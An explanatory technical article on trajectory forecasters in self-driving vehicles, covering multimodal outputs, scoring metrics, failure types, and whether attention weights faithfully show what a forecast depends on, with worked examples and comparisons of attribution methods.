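# Explaining trajectory forecasts in self-driving vehicles: what attention weights reveal about forecast failures

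## What does a motion forecaster predict, and how can it fail?

A motion forecaster, also called a trajectory predictor, is a model that predicts where the road users around a self-driving vehicle will go over the next several seconds, based on their recent motion and a map of the road. Today it is almost always a neural network. Most recent forecasters combine their inputs by attention, an operation that mixes information from many inputs according to weights the network computes for each scene. The weights belong to identifiable cars, pedestrians and pieces of lane, so engineers often take them to show what produced a forecast. Whether that interpretation is correct matters most when someone has to find out why a forecast went wrong.

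### Between perception and planning

Many self-driving systems split driving into three successive steps: perception, prediction and planning (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025, *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*). Perception turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts what those objects will do, and planning chooses the vehicle's own path. The planner uses the forecasts to exclude paths that could end in a collision, according to the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025). A forecast error can therefore lead the planner to choose a bad path. If the forecaster predicts that a waiting car will stay put and the car pulls out, the vehicle may be unable to stop before reaching it. If the forecaster wrongly predicts that the car will pull out, the vehicle brakes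 unnecessarily.

An agent is any road user in the scene, moving or parked, and the focal agent is the one whose future the model is predicting. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, the forecaster receives a history of each agent's state, sampled ten times a second: the centre, heading and size of a box around the agent, its velocity, and a flag for moments when the sensors had no valid measurement. The map consists of polylines, which are chains of points half a metre apart that trace lane centres, lane boundaries and road edges, with further elements for crosswalks, stop signs and speed bumps. The forecaster also receives the state of each traffic signal and the lanes it controls.

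A forecaster does not necessarily use all of this. MultiPath++, a Waymo model (Varadarajan, Hefny et al., 2021), centers the scene on the focal agent and keeps only the 128 road segments closest to that agent. A stop line outside those segments cannot affect the forecast through the map input, even if it looks relevant to a person studying the scene.

### Several futures at once

The same past can lead to different futures. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an intersection in a lane marked for both going straight and turning left. The driver knows which way the car will go, but the input may not reveal it. A model trained to predict a single path with the smallest squared error would do best by averaging the two paths, and that average crosses a part of the intersection where hardly anyone drives. Forecasters therefore output several alternative paths, called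 modes, each with a probability.

Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019), in *MultiPath*, expressed this output as a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves), and many later models kept the form. With $K$ modes and $T$ time steps, the probability density of a future path $s = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$ is

$$p(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}(s_t \mid m_{k,t},\, C_{k,t})$$

Here $w_k$ is the probability of mode $k$, and the $K$ probabilities sum to one. $\mathcal{N}$ is the bell curve. Its centre $m_{k,t}$ is where mode $k$ places the agent at time $t$, and the matrix $C_{k,t}$ sets how far and in which direction the curve spreads around that point. The product treats the errors at different moments within one mode as independent. This reduces the computation, but it isn't true of real cars, since one that is ahead of the prediction after three seconds will still be ahead a tenth of a second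 later.

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to recorded futures. For each recording, MultiPath++ finds the mode whose path is closest to the agent's actual path, treats that mode as the correct one, and adjusts both its path and its probability. A recording shows only one future, even when the driver might equally have turned left. A common result is mode collapse, in which several modes predict nearly the same path. To counter this, Chai and colleagues used anchors, a fixed set of typical trajectories that the network scores and adjusts to fit the scene. MultiPath++ learns its anchors during training.

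### Scoring a forecast

Much of the research uses three public datasets. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. In its standard task, as described in *MotionLM* (2023), a model receives one second of history and must output six paths, with likelihoods, for the next eight seconds. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) has 250,000 scenarios from six US cities, each with five seconds of history, six seconds to predict and one designated focal agent. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) is smaller, with 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. It was designed for detecting and tracking objects, but researchers also use it for forecasting.

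The most common score is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. For a true path $\hat{s}$ and $K$ predicted paths $s^1, \dots, s^K$ it is

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the average distance in metres between the true path and the predicted path for which that average is smallest. The final displacement error is the distance at the last time step, and minFDE is its smallest value over the $K$ paths. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends within a set distance of the true endpoint, which is 2.0 metres in Argoverse 2. Negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(\hat{s})$, evaluates the predicted mixture density at the true path, so it is the only one of these scores that uses the mode probabilities.

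In this example, a car approaches an intersection and turns left. The forecaster outputs three paths. Positions are in metres, sideways then forward, and each entry ends with the distance from the true position.

| Path | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the car did | (0, 8) | (−3, 14) | (−12, 18) | |
| Straight on, probability 0.85 | (0, 9): 1 m | (0, 18): 5 m | (0, 27): 15 m | 7 m |
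| Right turn, probability 0.10 | (0, 8): 0 m | (3, 14): 6 m | (12, 18): 24 m | 10 m |
| Left turn, probability 0.05 | (0, 8.5): 0.5 m | (−3, 15): 1 m | (−12, 19.5): 1.5 m | 1 m |

The minADE is 1 metre and the minFDE 1.5 metres, so the forecast scores well and Argoverse 2 would not count it as a miss. But the model gave the left turn a probability of only 0.05, and a planner that weighs futures by probability would have prepared for a car going straight on. Swapping the probabilities of the left turn and the straight path leaves the minADE at exactly 1 metre, but with bell curves about a metre wide, it lowers the negative log-likelihood by $\ln(0.85/0.05)$, or about 2.8.

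The blind spot is large on real data too. Wilson and colleagues report the Argoverse 2 leaderboard from December 2022, where the winner of that year's challenge had a miss rate of 0.19 with six paths and 0.60 with one. If the single path was the top-ranked of the six, the model predicted an acceptable endpoint but ranked an unacceptable one first in about 41% of scenarios. Some of those pairs will be near-duplicates in the same lane, so this isn't a count of wrong turns. Ettinger and colleagues found in a related experiment that minADE kept improving as they allowed a model more paths. Mean average precision, which penalises confident wrong paths, stopped improving at three paths for forecasts of three and five seconds and at six paths for eight seconds.

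An average over a dataset can also hide how much one input matters. Ettinger and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network on different sets of inputs. For vehicles, minADE was 2.63 metres with only the agent's own history and 1.54 metres with the map added. Adding a component for interactions between agents reduced it to 1.36 metres, and adding traffic signals reduced it to 1.34. The signals improved the average by only two centimetres, even though a red light clearly matters to a car facing it.

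### Kinds of failure

Forecasts go wrong in ways that call for different explanations.

Sometimes the agent's manoeuvre is missing from all of the predicted modes. A driver may turn left from a lane that doesn't permit it, while every predicted path follows the markings. Abdel Madjid and colleagues list such turns, along with speeding and running red lights, among the violations that forecasters have to allow for. Mode collapse can produce the same gap even when drivers obey the law. The scores reveal this failure, but it is hard to explain because explanation methods usually trace an existing output back to the inputs that produced it, and here the output of interest doesn't exist. An engineer has to work out why the model didn't predict the left turn, and the cause may lie in the training data rather than in the scene.

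In a misranked forecast, such as the one in the table above, the model includes the true manoeuvre but gives it a low probability. An explanation of the failure has to show why the left turn received only 0.05, or why a competing prediction received 0.85. It doesn't have to explain the shape of the left-turn path, which the model got right.

A forecaster may also predict the right lane but the wrong speed, so that the car reaches the crossing two seconds earlier than predicted. Ettinger and colleagues therefore use separate miss-rate thresholds for sideways and lengthways error. Both thresholds depend on the agent's speed and on how far ahead the forecast reaches. To explain a speed error, one would look first at what affects speed, such as a vehicle ahead, a signal or the agent's own braking, and much less at the lane geometry.

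A forecaster can also predict paths that leave the road or are physically impossible. Varadarajan and colleagues flag any predicted path with a turning radius below 3.5 metres, roughly the tightest turn a midsize saloon can make. This check doesn't need a record of what happened next, so a vehicle could run it while driving, without any explanation method. They also tried a version of the model that predicts acceleration and rate of turn, caps the curvature, and computes positions from those. This version limits how tightly a predicted path can bend, but it is more sensitive to errors in the measured current state.

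Those measurement errors can themselves cause a forecast to fail. Perception may report a parked car as creeping forward, or merge two cyclists into one object, and the forecaster then computes a reasonable future from a false description of the scene. Ettinger and colleagues found clearly larger position errors from a baseline onboard detector than from human labels, and they note that such noise raises the lowest minADE any forecaster could reach. Their dataset largely avoids the problem because its tracks come from an offline system that can also use sensor data recorded after the moment being labeled. A forecaster that scores well on it therefore had cleaner inputs than a car on the road can supply. Even an accurate explanation of the forecaster could trace a bad forecast only to the parked car's reported motion, and someone would still have to check the raw sensor data to find that the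 report was wrong.

### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Industrial forecasters have become much larger than the benchmark models. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained a family of Waymo models on 447,000 hours of driving. Each model predicts eight agents together, which can include the self-driving vehicle. It outputs a sequence of small displacements from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model outputs words, instead of a mixture of whole paths. Each step depends on what all eight agents did in the steps before. Prediction loss fell as a power law in computing budget.

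Better forecasts don't always come with better driving. The scores above are open-loop, meaning they compare a forecast with a recording, and nothing the vehicle does changes what happens next. A closed-loop test lets a planner act on the forecasts in simulation and scores the drive. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) paired leading forecasters with planners and found that higher open-loop accuracy did not always come with better closed-loop driving. In some cases, models with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, however, saw closed-loop results improve with scale. Both findings can hold, because the Waymo team enlarged one design that forecasts and plans, while Bouzidi and colleagues plugged different forecasters into separate planners, where consistency from one moment to the next also mattered.

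A single model increasingly does both forecasting and planning. Steiner, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning*, feed the vehicle's intended route into an attention-based forecaster so that it serves both tasks, and *UniMotion* (2026) combines both with traffic simulation. *Not All Agents Matter* (2026) reviews systems such as GenAD, which uses one network to turn sensor data into forecasts and a driving path. Waymo's public description of its system has also shifted towards a combined model. Abdel Madjid and colleagues still described the system as modular, but Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a "World Decoder" that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the vehicle's own trajectories. Company slides by Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, show driving actions and agent predictions as outputs of the same component.

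Combining the tasks has drawbacks. Seo et al. (2026), in *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, report that the two objectives conflict inside a shared encoder, and that the conflict does the most damage in models small enough for modest onboard hardware. A joint model also gives engineers less to inspect when they trace a failure. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents a Waymo dataset for end-to-end driving, lists interpretability among the benefits of the modular design. In a modular system, the forecast is a separate output that an engineer can check before the planner uses it. A joint model may still output a forecast, but its driving decision need not depend on it.

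### What an explanation is for

Motzkus and colleagues, who work partly at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, write that developers currently handle failure cases by retraining the model on new data, because its black-box design makes the root cause hard to find. Debugging is the most obvious use for an explanation, and it can take hours. A runtime warning, by contrast, has to arrive within a fraction of a second, while the vehicle can still slow down. Engineers would also like to use explanations as evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. That evidence has to convince a skeptical assessor.

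These uses require different things from an explanation. Debugging and safety arguments depend on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two for language models and warned that confusing them is dangerous.

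Suppose a forecaster predicts that a car will stop at a crosswalk, and the explanation highlights a pedestrian who is about to cross. The explanation is plausible, but if an engineer deletes the pedestrian from the input and the model still makes the same forecast, it is unfaithful. The car may already have been braking, so its history was enough to predict the stop. If the explanation had instead highlighted a parked van on the far side of the road, most people would have dismissed it. But if deleting the van changes the forecast, that explanation is faithful, and the engineer has found an unwanted dependence in the model.

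A runtime warning can be useful without identifying the cause of a failure. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation tool for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The tool would help users make better decisions, even though the highlighted text has no bearing on how the model reached its answer. Similarly, a pattern inside a forecaster might reliably accompany bad forecasts without helping anyone find their cause.

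Asking people whether an explanation looks sensible therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out human-made answer keys, since an explanation has to cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They don't expect any method to be faithful everywhere, and propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. A method might do well on cars following a lane but badly at crowded crossings, which matter more to a safety engineer.

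## How does attention work inside a forecaster, and what do its weights measure?

What an attention weight measures depends on the arithmetic that produces it.

### From tokens to weights

A forecaster first turns each input element, such as a car's history or a piece of lane, into a token: a vector, often of 256 numbers, that stands for that element. Attention then updates each token with information from other tokens. From the vector $x_i$ of the token it is updating, the network computes a query $q_i$. From every token $j$ that it can draw on, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$:

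$$q_i = x_i W^q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^k, \qquad v_j = x_j W^v$$

The network learns the three matrices in training and uses the same ones for every token. The query and the key determine how much of token $j$ enters the update, and the value determines what enters. The rest takes three steps:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(e_{im})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

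The score $e_{ij}$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$ so that long vectors don't produce extreme scores. The softmax, the middle formula, turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. The network then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. An attention weight therefore measures how much of one value vector goes into the sum, and the forecast isn't part of the formula.

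Most models run several of these computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. They join the heads' outputs end to end, multiply by an output matrix $W^o$, and add the result to the original token:

$$x_i' = x_i + [z_i^1, \dots, z_i^H]\, W^o$$

The $x_i$ term in this sum is the residual connection, which carries the old token unchanged past the attention step. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the new tokens.

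In a forecaster, attention can run between agents, from agents to lanes and signals, or between moments in one agent's history. It can also run from mode queries to the scene. A mode query is a vector that collects information from the scene tokens, and there is usually one for each predicted future. The network then converts each query into a path and a probability.

### Four forecasters and their weights

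*Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine and colleagues, 2021) keeps one token for each agent at each time step. Attention over all the tokens at once would take a lot of computation, so the layers alternate between comparing one agent's time steps and comparing all the agents at one time step. Further layers take their queries from the agents and their keys and values from the road. For the Waymo dataset, the model allows 128 agents and 91 time steps, including the future steps it has to predict. Its encoder, the part that processes the scene, has five agent-to-agent layers of four heads each. Each head produces an agent-by-agent grid of weights at every time step, which makes about 1,800 grids for one scene, and an engineer has to choose which to plot. The weights from agents to the road are easier to interpret because these layers never update the road tokens, so a weight on a piece of lane refers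 only to that piece.

*Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of combining inputs in a family of Waymo models. In late fusion, each type of input has its own encoder, and only the mode queries combine them. In early fusion, all tokens go through one encoder, where any token can draw on any other. Hierarchical fusion uses separate encoders first, then a shared one. Some versions also use latent queries, which are learned vectors that number fewer than the inputs, in one setting a quarter as many. The first layer gathers the inputs into these latents, and later layers work only with the latents. In these versions, an engineer can plot the weights from latents to inputs and from mode queries to latents, but no single weight connects a mode to a car.

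*Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presented a model called MTR. MTR and its successors took first place in Waymo's prediction challenge in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025). In MTR's encoder, each token attends only to its 16 nearest neighbours. The decoder, which produces the paths, has 64 mode queries, each starting from a typical endpoint. Each query attends to agents and to the map in separate steps, so an engineer can plot which cars and lanes received weight for a particular mode.

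Such plots are easy to misread in two ways. MTR normalises the two sets of weights separately, so a weight of 0.3 on a car isn't comparable with 0.3 on a lane. The decoder also gives each query only the 128 pieces of map closest to the path it has predicted so far. If a plot shows high weights on the lanes beneath the predicted path, that is partly because the decoder had already excluded most of the others.

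In *Real-Time Motion Prediction via Heterogeneous Polyline Transformer with Relative Pose Encoding*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2023) also restrict attention to near neighbours. In their model, HPTR, map tokens attend to map tokens, signals attend to the map, and agents attend to both. Six anchors per agent, which serve as mode queries, then attend to the 360 nearest tokens of any kind. HPTR measures distance in a straight line, so a car that is close by road but far across a junction may fall outside the set and get no weight, however relevant it is.

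| Model | Weights an engineer could plot | Separate weights for each mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scene Transformer | Agent to agent at one moment; moment to moment for one agent; agent to road element | In the decoder only, and only over agents and time |
| Wayformer | Token to token in the encoder; latent to input; mode query to encoded scene | Yes, but they may fall on latents |
| MTR | Token to its neighbours; mode query to agent; mode query to map | Yes, for agents and map separately |
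| HPTR | Map to map; signal to map; agent to map and signals; anchor to all nearby tokens | Yes, for six anchors |

Changing which tokens can attend to each other changes the attention plots but not necessarily the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues trained HPTR in four arrangements, including one in which tokens of different types exchanged no information until the anchors collected it. The average minFDE ranged only from 1.145 to 1.169 metres. Nayakanti and colleagues likewise found that the choice of fusion method mattered much less to accuracy as their models grew. An engineer therefore can't infer from good accuracy that the weights are concentrated on the road users that matter.

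### A large weight with a small contribution

Developers interpret these weights as influence. In *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention*, Demmler, Tamke and colleagues (2024) built a forecaster and drew its weights as lines between road users. In one scene a car waits for two pedestrians, and the thickest line runs to the pedestrian who will clear the car's path last. They take this as an indication that the forecast considers him. In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) plotted HPTR's agent attention in a scene where a car far behind the focal agent had a high weight and the car in front a low one. They conclude that the car in front barely influences the prediction. Both conclusions assume that a weight measures influence, although only the pedestrian plot is plausible.

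A small calculation shows how that assumption can fail. Suppose that, in one head of one layer, the focal car's token attends to a lead car, a pedestrian and a parked car, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the weights.

| Token | Score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
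| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead car | 2 | 0.665 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.245 | 1.5 | 0.367 |
| Parked car | 0 | 0.090 | 0.3 | 0.027 |

The model multiplies each value vector by its weight before summing, and the pedestrian's value vector is much longer than the lead car's. The pedestrian therefore contributes almost three times as much as the lead car, but an attention plot would show only the weights, and the lead car's weight is by far the largest.

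An agent's contribution also differs from the effect of deleting that agent, because the softmax redistributes the deleted agent's weight among the remaining tokens. If the lead car is removed from the input, the pedestrian's weight rises from 0.245 to 0.731 and the pedestrian's contribution from 0.367 to 1.097, even though the car contributed only 0.133. In this example the lead car mattered mainly because it held the pedestrian's weight down. Experiments that change the input are needed to show whether trained forecasters often behave like this.

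### Other gaps between weight and influence

The residual connection gives the focal agent's own history a route to the forecast that no attention weight measures. If the focal car's token had length 5 in the example, the three contributions in the table could together change it by at most about 10%. Even with all the weight on the pedestrian, the change would be no more than 30%. The route is even more direct in Demmler and colleagues' model, where the last processing stage receives features of the agent's trajectory that bypass the scene encoder. The history of the car waiting at the crosswalk may already suggest a slow start, and the thick line to the pedestrian can't show whether the history or the pedestrian produced the forecast.

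They also retrained the model without the direct connections between agents. Its error on brier-minFDE, which is minFDE plus a penalty for low confidence in the best path, rose only from 2.23 to 2.27. A model can therefore forecast nearly as well without the connections an engineer would most like to plot, although agents could still affect one another through the lane tokens they shared. These errors are averages over many scenes, so they don't establish what happened at the crosswalk.

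By the later layers, a token contains information about more than the object it is named after. In Scene Transformer, thirteen attention layers come before the encoder's last agent-to-agent layer, so a high weight on a cyclist in that layer may bring in information about a bus that was added to the cyclist's token earlier. The bus can also affect the forecast through the cyclist even if it has no weight in the plotted layer. In MTR, the agent tokens that reach the decoder also include a preliminary forecast of each agent's future, so a weight on a car applies to both its past motion and a guess about where it will go.

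Averaging over heads loses information too. Suppose one head puts 0.9 on a pedestrian and 0.1 on a lead car, and another head does the opposite. The averaged plot shows 0.5 on each, the same as if both heads had weighted the two equally. But the heads have different value matrices, so one might carry information about speed while the other carries information about position.

Softmax weights also can't show that nothing in the scene matters, because they always sum to one. They depend only on differences between scores, so two parked cars that each score −5 get weights of 0.5 each, the same as two cars that each score +5. A network can learn to give irrelevant tokens near-zero value vectors or, where the design allows it, to put the weight on the focal token itself. Neither is visible in a plot that shows only the weights on other agents, rescaled to sum to one. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi,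 Mercurius et al., 2024) adds a gate that suppresses information from agents judged irrelevant.

Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show the direction of an agent's influence. A pedestrian with a weight of 0.4 may have raised or lowered the probability that the focal car stops. That direction depends on the value vector and on how later layers process it.

With latent queries, a mode query's weights fall on latents rather than on individual agents. If a latent drew 0.3 of its content from a pedestrian and 0.3 from a bus, and a mode query then puts 0.8 on that latent, the weights can't show which part of the content the mode used. Multiplying gives 0.24 for each, but that is only an estimate of how information could have flowed. Early fusion makes it similarly difficult to study the tokens themselves. *Words in Motion* (2024) analyses vectors inside several forecasters, and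 for an early-fusion Wayformer it takes them from the input stage, before attention has mixed agents with map.

### Which mode did an agent support?

Encoder attention alone can't explain a misranked forecast, because the encoder runs once and every mode starts from its output. Scene Transformer, for example, copies the finished encoding six times, attaches a different label to each copy, and then predicts six different futures. In the earlier example of the left-turning car, the same encoder plot would accompany both the straight path at 0.85 and the left turn at 0.05. If the plot highlights an oncoming car, that car may have raised the straight path's score, lowered the left turn's, or affected only the predicted speed in both.

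Decoder weights differ between modes, but they only partly show which inputs influenced each predicted future. Scene Transformer's decoder does not attend to the road, so it has no lane weights for individual futures. In MTR, the mode queries also attend to one another in every decoder layer, so the left-turn query can get information about the oncoming car from the straight-on query without putting any weight on the car itself.

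The probabilities create a further link between modes. Each mode has a raw score $\ell_k$, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(\ell_k)}{\sum_m \exp(\ell_m)}$$

An oncoming car that raises the logit of the straight path lowers the probability of the left turn, even if the left turn's logit doesn't change. A plot of the left-turn query's weights could therefore show no weight on that car.

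### Three ways to correct the weights

**Value-norm weighting** replaces the weight with the length of what it multiplies. For one layer with $H$ heads,

$$N_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^h\, v_j^h\, W^{o,h} \Big\rVert$$

where $W^{o,h}$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $h$. In the worked example, with a single head and an output matrix that leaves lengths unchanged, the pedestrian's share of the total becomes 0.70, the lead car's 0.25 and the parked car's 0.05. The formula also deals with the heads properly, since it adds their vectors before measuring the length, so heads that cancel each other produce a small number. An engineer can compare $N_{ij}$ with the length of $x_i$ to see how much of the updated token came through the residual connection.

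Value-norm weighting still covers only one layer, and it measures a vector's length but not its direction. A long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on later layers. HPTR also adds a learned constant to every value. Because the weights sum to one, the full constant enters the update whatever the individual weights are, but value-norm weighting counts a share of it towards each neighbour.

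**Attention rollout** deals with the mixing of tokens across layers. It averages the heads of layer $l$ into one matrix $\bar{A}_l$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}_l + I\right), \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\, \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of the original token $j$ has reached token $i$ after $L$ layers. Suppose that in the first of two layers, the pedestrian's token puts 0.6 of its weight on the lead car, while the focal car puts none there. In the second layer, the focal car divides its weight equally between the pedestrian and itself. A plot of the focal car's second-layer attention shows no weight on the lead car. Rollout gives the lead car a weight of $0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.075$ because it includes the indirect route through the pedestrian.

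The factor of one half is an assumption that the residual connection contributes half of every update, though the real proportion varies with the lengths of the vectors. Rollout also ignores value vectors and feed-forward networks, averages the heads, and does not distinguish positive from negative contributions. It has to be adapted before it can be used on a forecaster. Scene Transformer alternates between attention over time and attention over agents, so both kinds of attention have to be expanded into matrices over all 11,648 combinations of agent and time step, plus the road tokens. Rollout can be extended through Wayformer's latents, but it only distributes credit among the inputs to each latent. Rollout through the encoder alone gives the same result for every mode.

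**Gradient-weighted attention** starts from a chosen output $y$, such as the logit of the left-turn mode, and asks how sensitive that output is to each weight. A common form is

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\!\left(0,\; \alpha_{ij}^h\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^h}\right)$$

The derivative has a simple meaning. Within one head, let $g_i = \partial y / \partial z_i$ be the direction in which a small change of the attention output raises $y$ fastest. Then

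$$\alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot (\alpha_{ij}\, v_j)$$

which is the contribution from the worked example, measured along the direction that matters to the chosen output. This supplies the sign, and it also makes encoder weights specific to a mode, since $g_i$ takes account of everything between that layer and the output.

To continue with invented numbers, let $y$ be the logit of the mode in which the focal car keeps going, and let $g_i = (1, 0)$. Let the value vectors be $(0.2, 0)$ for the lead car, $(-0.9, 1.2)$ for the pedestrian and $(0, 0.3)$ for the parked car, with the same lengths as before. The products are $+0.133$, $-0.220$ and $0$. The pedestrian now has the strongest effect, and it counts against driving on. But the maximum in the formula sets negative terms to zero, so a standard plot would show only the lead car. An engineer trying to find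 out why a mode received too little probability needs the negative terms.

Some versions combine the gradient with the idea behind rollout by starting from $R = I$ and replacing $R$ with $R + G_l R$ at each layer. They still leave out the feed-forward networks, and each mode needs its own backward pass. The larger limitation is that a derivative describes a small change to one weight with the other weights held fixed. Deleting the lead car in the worked example raised the pedestrian's weight from 0.245 to 0.731, and a derivative taken with the lead car still present can be far off for a change that large. To find out what the forecast would have been without the lead car, the engineer has to delete it and run the model again.

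## Do attention maps show what a forecast depends on?

Deleting an agent and rerunning the model is a simple way to test whether a forecast depends on that agent, but developers who offer attention as an explanation have mostly relied on plots of selected scenes. Two groups have also measured how well attention performs, but neither compared it with a simple rule such as assuming that the nearest agent matters most.

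### The case for attention

Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already computes them, and each token in a forecaster starts out as something an engineer can identify. *Explainable multimodal trajectory prediction using attention models* (Zhang and Li, 2022) proposed using a transformer-based forecaster's learned attention to explain its predictions. *Towards explainable motion prediction using heterogeneous graph representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2023) cites Zhang and Li for that proposal and for the argument that a graph with several kinds of node can combine road layout, traffic rules and interactions between agents. It mentions no test of Zhang and Li's explanations.

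Demmler and colleagues supported their attention plots with one chosen scene, in which the car waits for two pedestrians. In the path the model is most confident in, the car waits and then pulls away slowly, as it did in the recording. In the other paths, it accelerates harder. The plotted weights come from the scene encoder and are the same for every path, so they can't explain why the model gave the cautious path the highest confidence. The model also connects each agent directly to only the five nearest agents, so a pedestrian directly in front of the car has a good chance of getting the thickest line in the plot whether or not the forecast depends on him.

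Carrasco Limeros and colleagues built their own forecaster, XHGP (Explainable Heterogeneous Graph-based Policy). It represents a scene as a graph whose nodes are vehicles, pedestrians and 20-metre pieces of lane. Edges connect nodes that can exchange information, and a vehicle has an edge to another agent only if the two are less than 20 metres apart. Object-level attention divides weight among neighbours of one type, such as all the pedestrians near a car. Type-level attention then divides weight among the types. The plots show the two levels combined as lines whose thickness varies with the weight.

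In this two-stage design, a lone pedestrian within 20 metres of a car gets an object-level weight of exactly 1, whatever he is doing, because the softmax includes no other pedestrian. Only the type-level weight can reduce his line in the plot.

Designing XHGP for explanation did not make its forecasts less accurate than those of the model it extends. On nuScenes, its minADE over ten paths was 0.94 metres, against 0.95 metres when the same team reran the older model.

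Carrasco Limeros and colleagues compared the attention weights with GNNExplainer, a method for graph networks that searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce a given forecast. It gives every edge and feature a mask value between 0 and 1, then adjusts the values to keep the forecast close to the original while penalising large masks. An engineer can run it separately for each mode, which isn't possible with encoder attention. At a T-junction, it highlighted the crossing pedestrians for the mode that turned right and gave more importance to the surrounding cars for the mode that went straight on. In the plotted scenes, attention and GNNExplainer mostly highlighted the same interactions.

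They also tested both methods across scenes, which makes XHGP's explanations the best tested of these. They selected the parts of each graph that scored at least 0.8, then reran the model either without those parts or with only those parts. They counted a forecast as changed if it moved by 2 metres or more.

| Method | Share of the graph selected | Forecasts that changed after removing the selection | Forecasts that changed after keeping only the selection |
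| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 36% | 57% | 96% |
| GNNExplainer | 19% | 47% | 97% |

Removing the parts with high attention changed more than half of the forecasts, so those parts did matter. But they made up almost twice as much of the graph as the parts GNNExplainer selected, and removing more of the input tends to change a forecast more. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues note that the result depends on the threshold. Without a run that removes a random 36% of the graph, we can't tell whether the forecasts changed because the high-attention parts were especially important or because so much was removed.

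Both methods did worse in the last column. The selected parts alone reproduced the forecast in only 4% of cases for attention and 3% for GNNExplainer, even though GNNExplainer is designed to find a part that is sufficient. This may be because a hard cut at 0.8 discards many moderately important lanes that the forecast needs together. Hiding half of the lanes from the model raised its minADE over five paths from 1.27 to 2.11 metres.

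XHGP put a surprising amount of attention on pedestrians and vehicles that took no real part in the traffic, such as people on the pavement. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suggest that the model uses these agents to infer where the road ends, since its map contains only lane centrelines. If that is right, the attention map is faithful even though it looks implausible. An engineer could check by deleting the people on the pavement from the input and seeing whether the predicted path drifts towards the kerb.

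They did edit scenes in this way, but to study the forecasts rather than to check the attention plots. In one scene, they placed a stopped car in front of the focal agent. Most of the predicted paths then turned right instead of going straight, and the most probable path kept straight at a much lower speed. In another, they rerouted a bicycle across the focal agent's path and removed the car ahead. Seven of the ten predictions slowed sharply, while three turned right. When they left the car ahead in place, the predictions were less cautious and followed it. These edits show what the forecast depends on in a few chosen scenes. Comparing how much each edit changed the forecast with the edited agent's attention weight would have tested the weights too.

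In *SMEMO*, Marchetti, Becattini and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian forecaster that stores information about all agents in a shared memory and reads from it at every step of the forecast. A softmax produces the read weights, much as in attention. To make these weights interpretable, the researchers reserved five memory slots for each agent and let the model read only other agents' slots. They used the total weight on a neighbour's slots as the attention to that neighbour.

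Marchetti and colleagues plotted attention weights for one synthetic and one real scene, each with three pedestrians. In the real scene, the weights rose between two people on course to collide, while the third person's weights on the other two showed no clear peak. They interpret a weight of 0.5 on each of two neighbours as a sign that no interaction is relevant, but two neighbours who mattered equally would also get 0.5 each.

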